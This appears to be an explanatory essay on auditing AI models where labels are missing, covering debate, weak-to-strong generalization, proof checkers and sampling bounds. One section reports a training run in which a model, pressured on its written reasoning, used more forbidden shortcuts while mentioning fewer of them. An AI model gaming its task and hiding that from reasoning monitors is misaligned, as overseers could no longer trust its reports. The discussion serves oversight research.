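In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories that they could not read in full. Experts who had read the story argued over the answer and could show the judge quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two experts, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

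Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Without the story or a debate, human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time and weaker language models 48%. With a debate, the figures rose to 88% for the humans and 76% for the models.

These judges lacked information, which a quotation can supply. A lack of skill may be harder to overcome. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped weak judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

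*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) asks instead what a strong model learns from a weak one's mistaken labels. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

Share of gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

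If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on weak labels, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 for a range of language tasks. A method that reinforced the strong model's own confident answers recovered more. The results were much worse on the human preference data used to train ChatGPT.

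All of these experiments use questions that people can already answer, since the researchers could not have scored them otherwise. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results look too good, because a strong model's training data probably includes examples of people doing similar tasks. It will include no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

Extending the results to harder tasks is therefore an extrapolation, like using judges who release 90% of defendants to predict what would happen if a court released everyone. Suppose a grader is right about 90% of answers on one-hour tasks, 87% on four-hour tasks and 84% on 16-hour tasks, equally often for right and wrong answers. The trend suggests about 81% on 64-hour tasks. If the grader marks 30% of the answers to those as wrong, then:

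(0.30 − 0.19) / (0.81 − 0.19) = 18%

But if its accuracy on those tasks is really 70%, it would report the same 30% even if every answer were right. An 11-point error in the extrapolated accuracy therefore changes the estimated error rate from 18% to zero, and without labels for those tasks, no one can detect the mistake.

### Why machine-checked proofs are different

A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier steps and the rules of logic. It doesn't need to be as capable as the model that found the proof, so labels are available even for formal proofs at the frontier of mathematics, such as the work on the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Kelly and colleagues cite.

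A proof checker's labels also remain correct when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model might perform better than usual, but a proof that passes the checker is valid regardless of why the model produced it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

A proof checker rejects failed attempts, and the model can try again until it succeeds. Most other work has no equivalent check. A bad business plan can look just like a good one, so the model gets no signal to try again, and the client may act on the bad plan. Even within mathematics, a proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting or whether the model's plain-English summary of it is accurate. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's error rate on business plans from the fact that every proof it delivered was valid.

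### Training a model on the auditor's labels

Labels can also become less useful for auditing when developers train a model on them. If training penalises only the errors that people can see, the model may make fewer errors or make errors that are harder to see.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. After training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, words associated with forbidden shortcuts became 61% less common in it. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

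If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures work out as follows for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

An auditor who could find only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would report a 10% fall when the total had risen by 26%. Weighting by the detection rate from the start of training would not help, because training had changed that rate. The 61% fall is larger than the 10% fall in mentioned shortcuts because it is measured in words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words.

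In a comparable run without the same pressure on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. Google could detect the change only because it also examined the solutions. An auditor should likewise keep at least one check out of training and use it on a random sample each time the model changes.

### What an auditor can still learn

Some labels arrive late. A forecast of next year's sales can be graded once that year ends, and a flaw that a security review missed may come to light when someone exploits it. The auditor can record the model's outputs now and grade them later. The first outcomes to arrive may not be typical, and undiscovered flaws remain unlabelled, so early results need the same corrections as any other selected sample. A newer model may also have replaced the one under audit by the time the labels arrive.

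Partial checks can help sooner. Suppose a model writes reports of 20 factual claims each, too long for anyone to check in full. An auditor checks one random claim from each of 400 reports and finds that 20 of these 400 claims are false, so about 5% of all claims are false. The share of reports with at least one false claim could be anywhere from 5%, if every claim in those reports is false, to 100%, if every report has one false claim. If errors were independent, it would be about 64%. Checking several claims in each of a few reports would show how concentrated the errors are.

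Contradictions also reveal some errors when the right answer is unknown. Suppose an auditor asks each question in two equivalent ways, and the model's two answers contradict each other for 12% of questions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 6% of all answers are wrong. The error rate could be higher because consistent answers can also be wrong.

Such a minimum can narrow a bound. In the earlier example, a program checked 60% of a model's outputs and found 90% of them correct, which put the overall accuracy between 54% and 94%. If contradictions show that at least 6% of the unchecked outputs are wrong, the upper limit falls to 91.6%. If delayed outcomes show that at least half of the unchecked outputs are right, the lower limit rises to 74%. The range is still wide, but it doesn't depend on a weaker grader being right about work it can't check.
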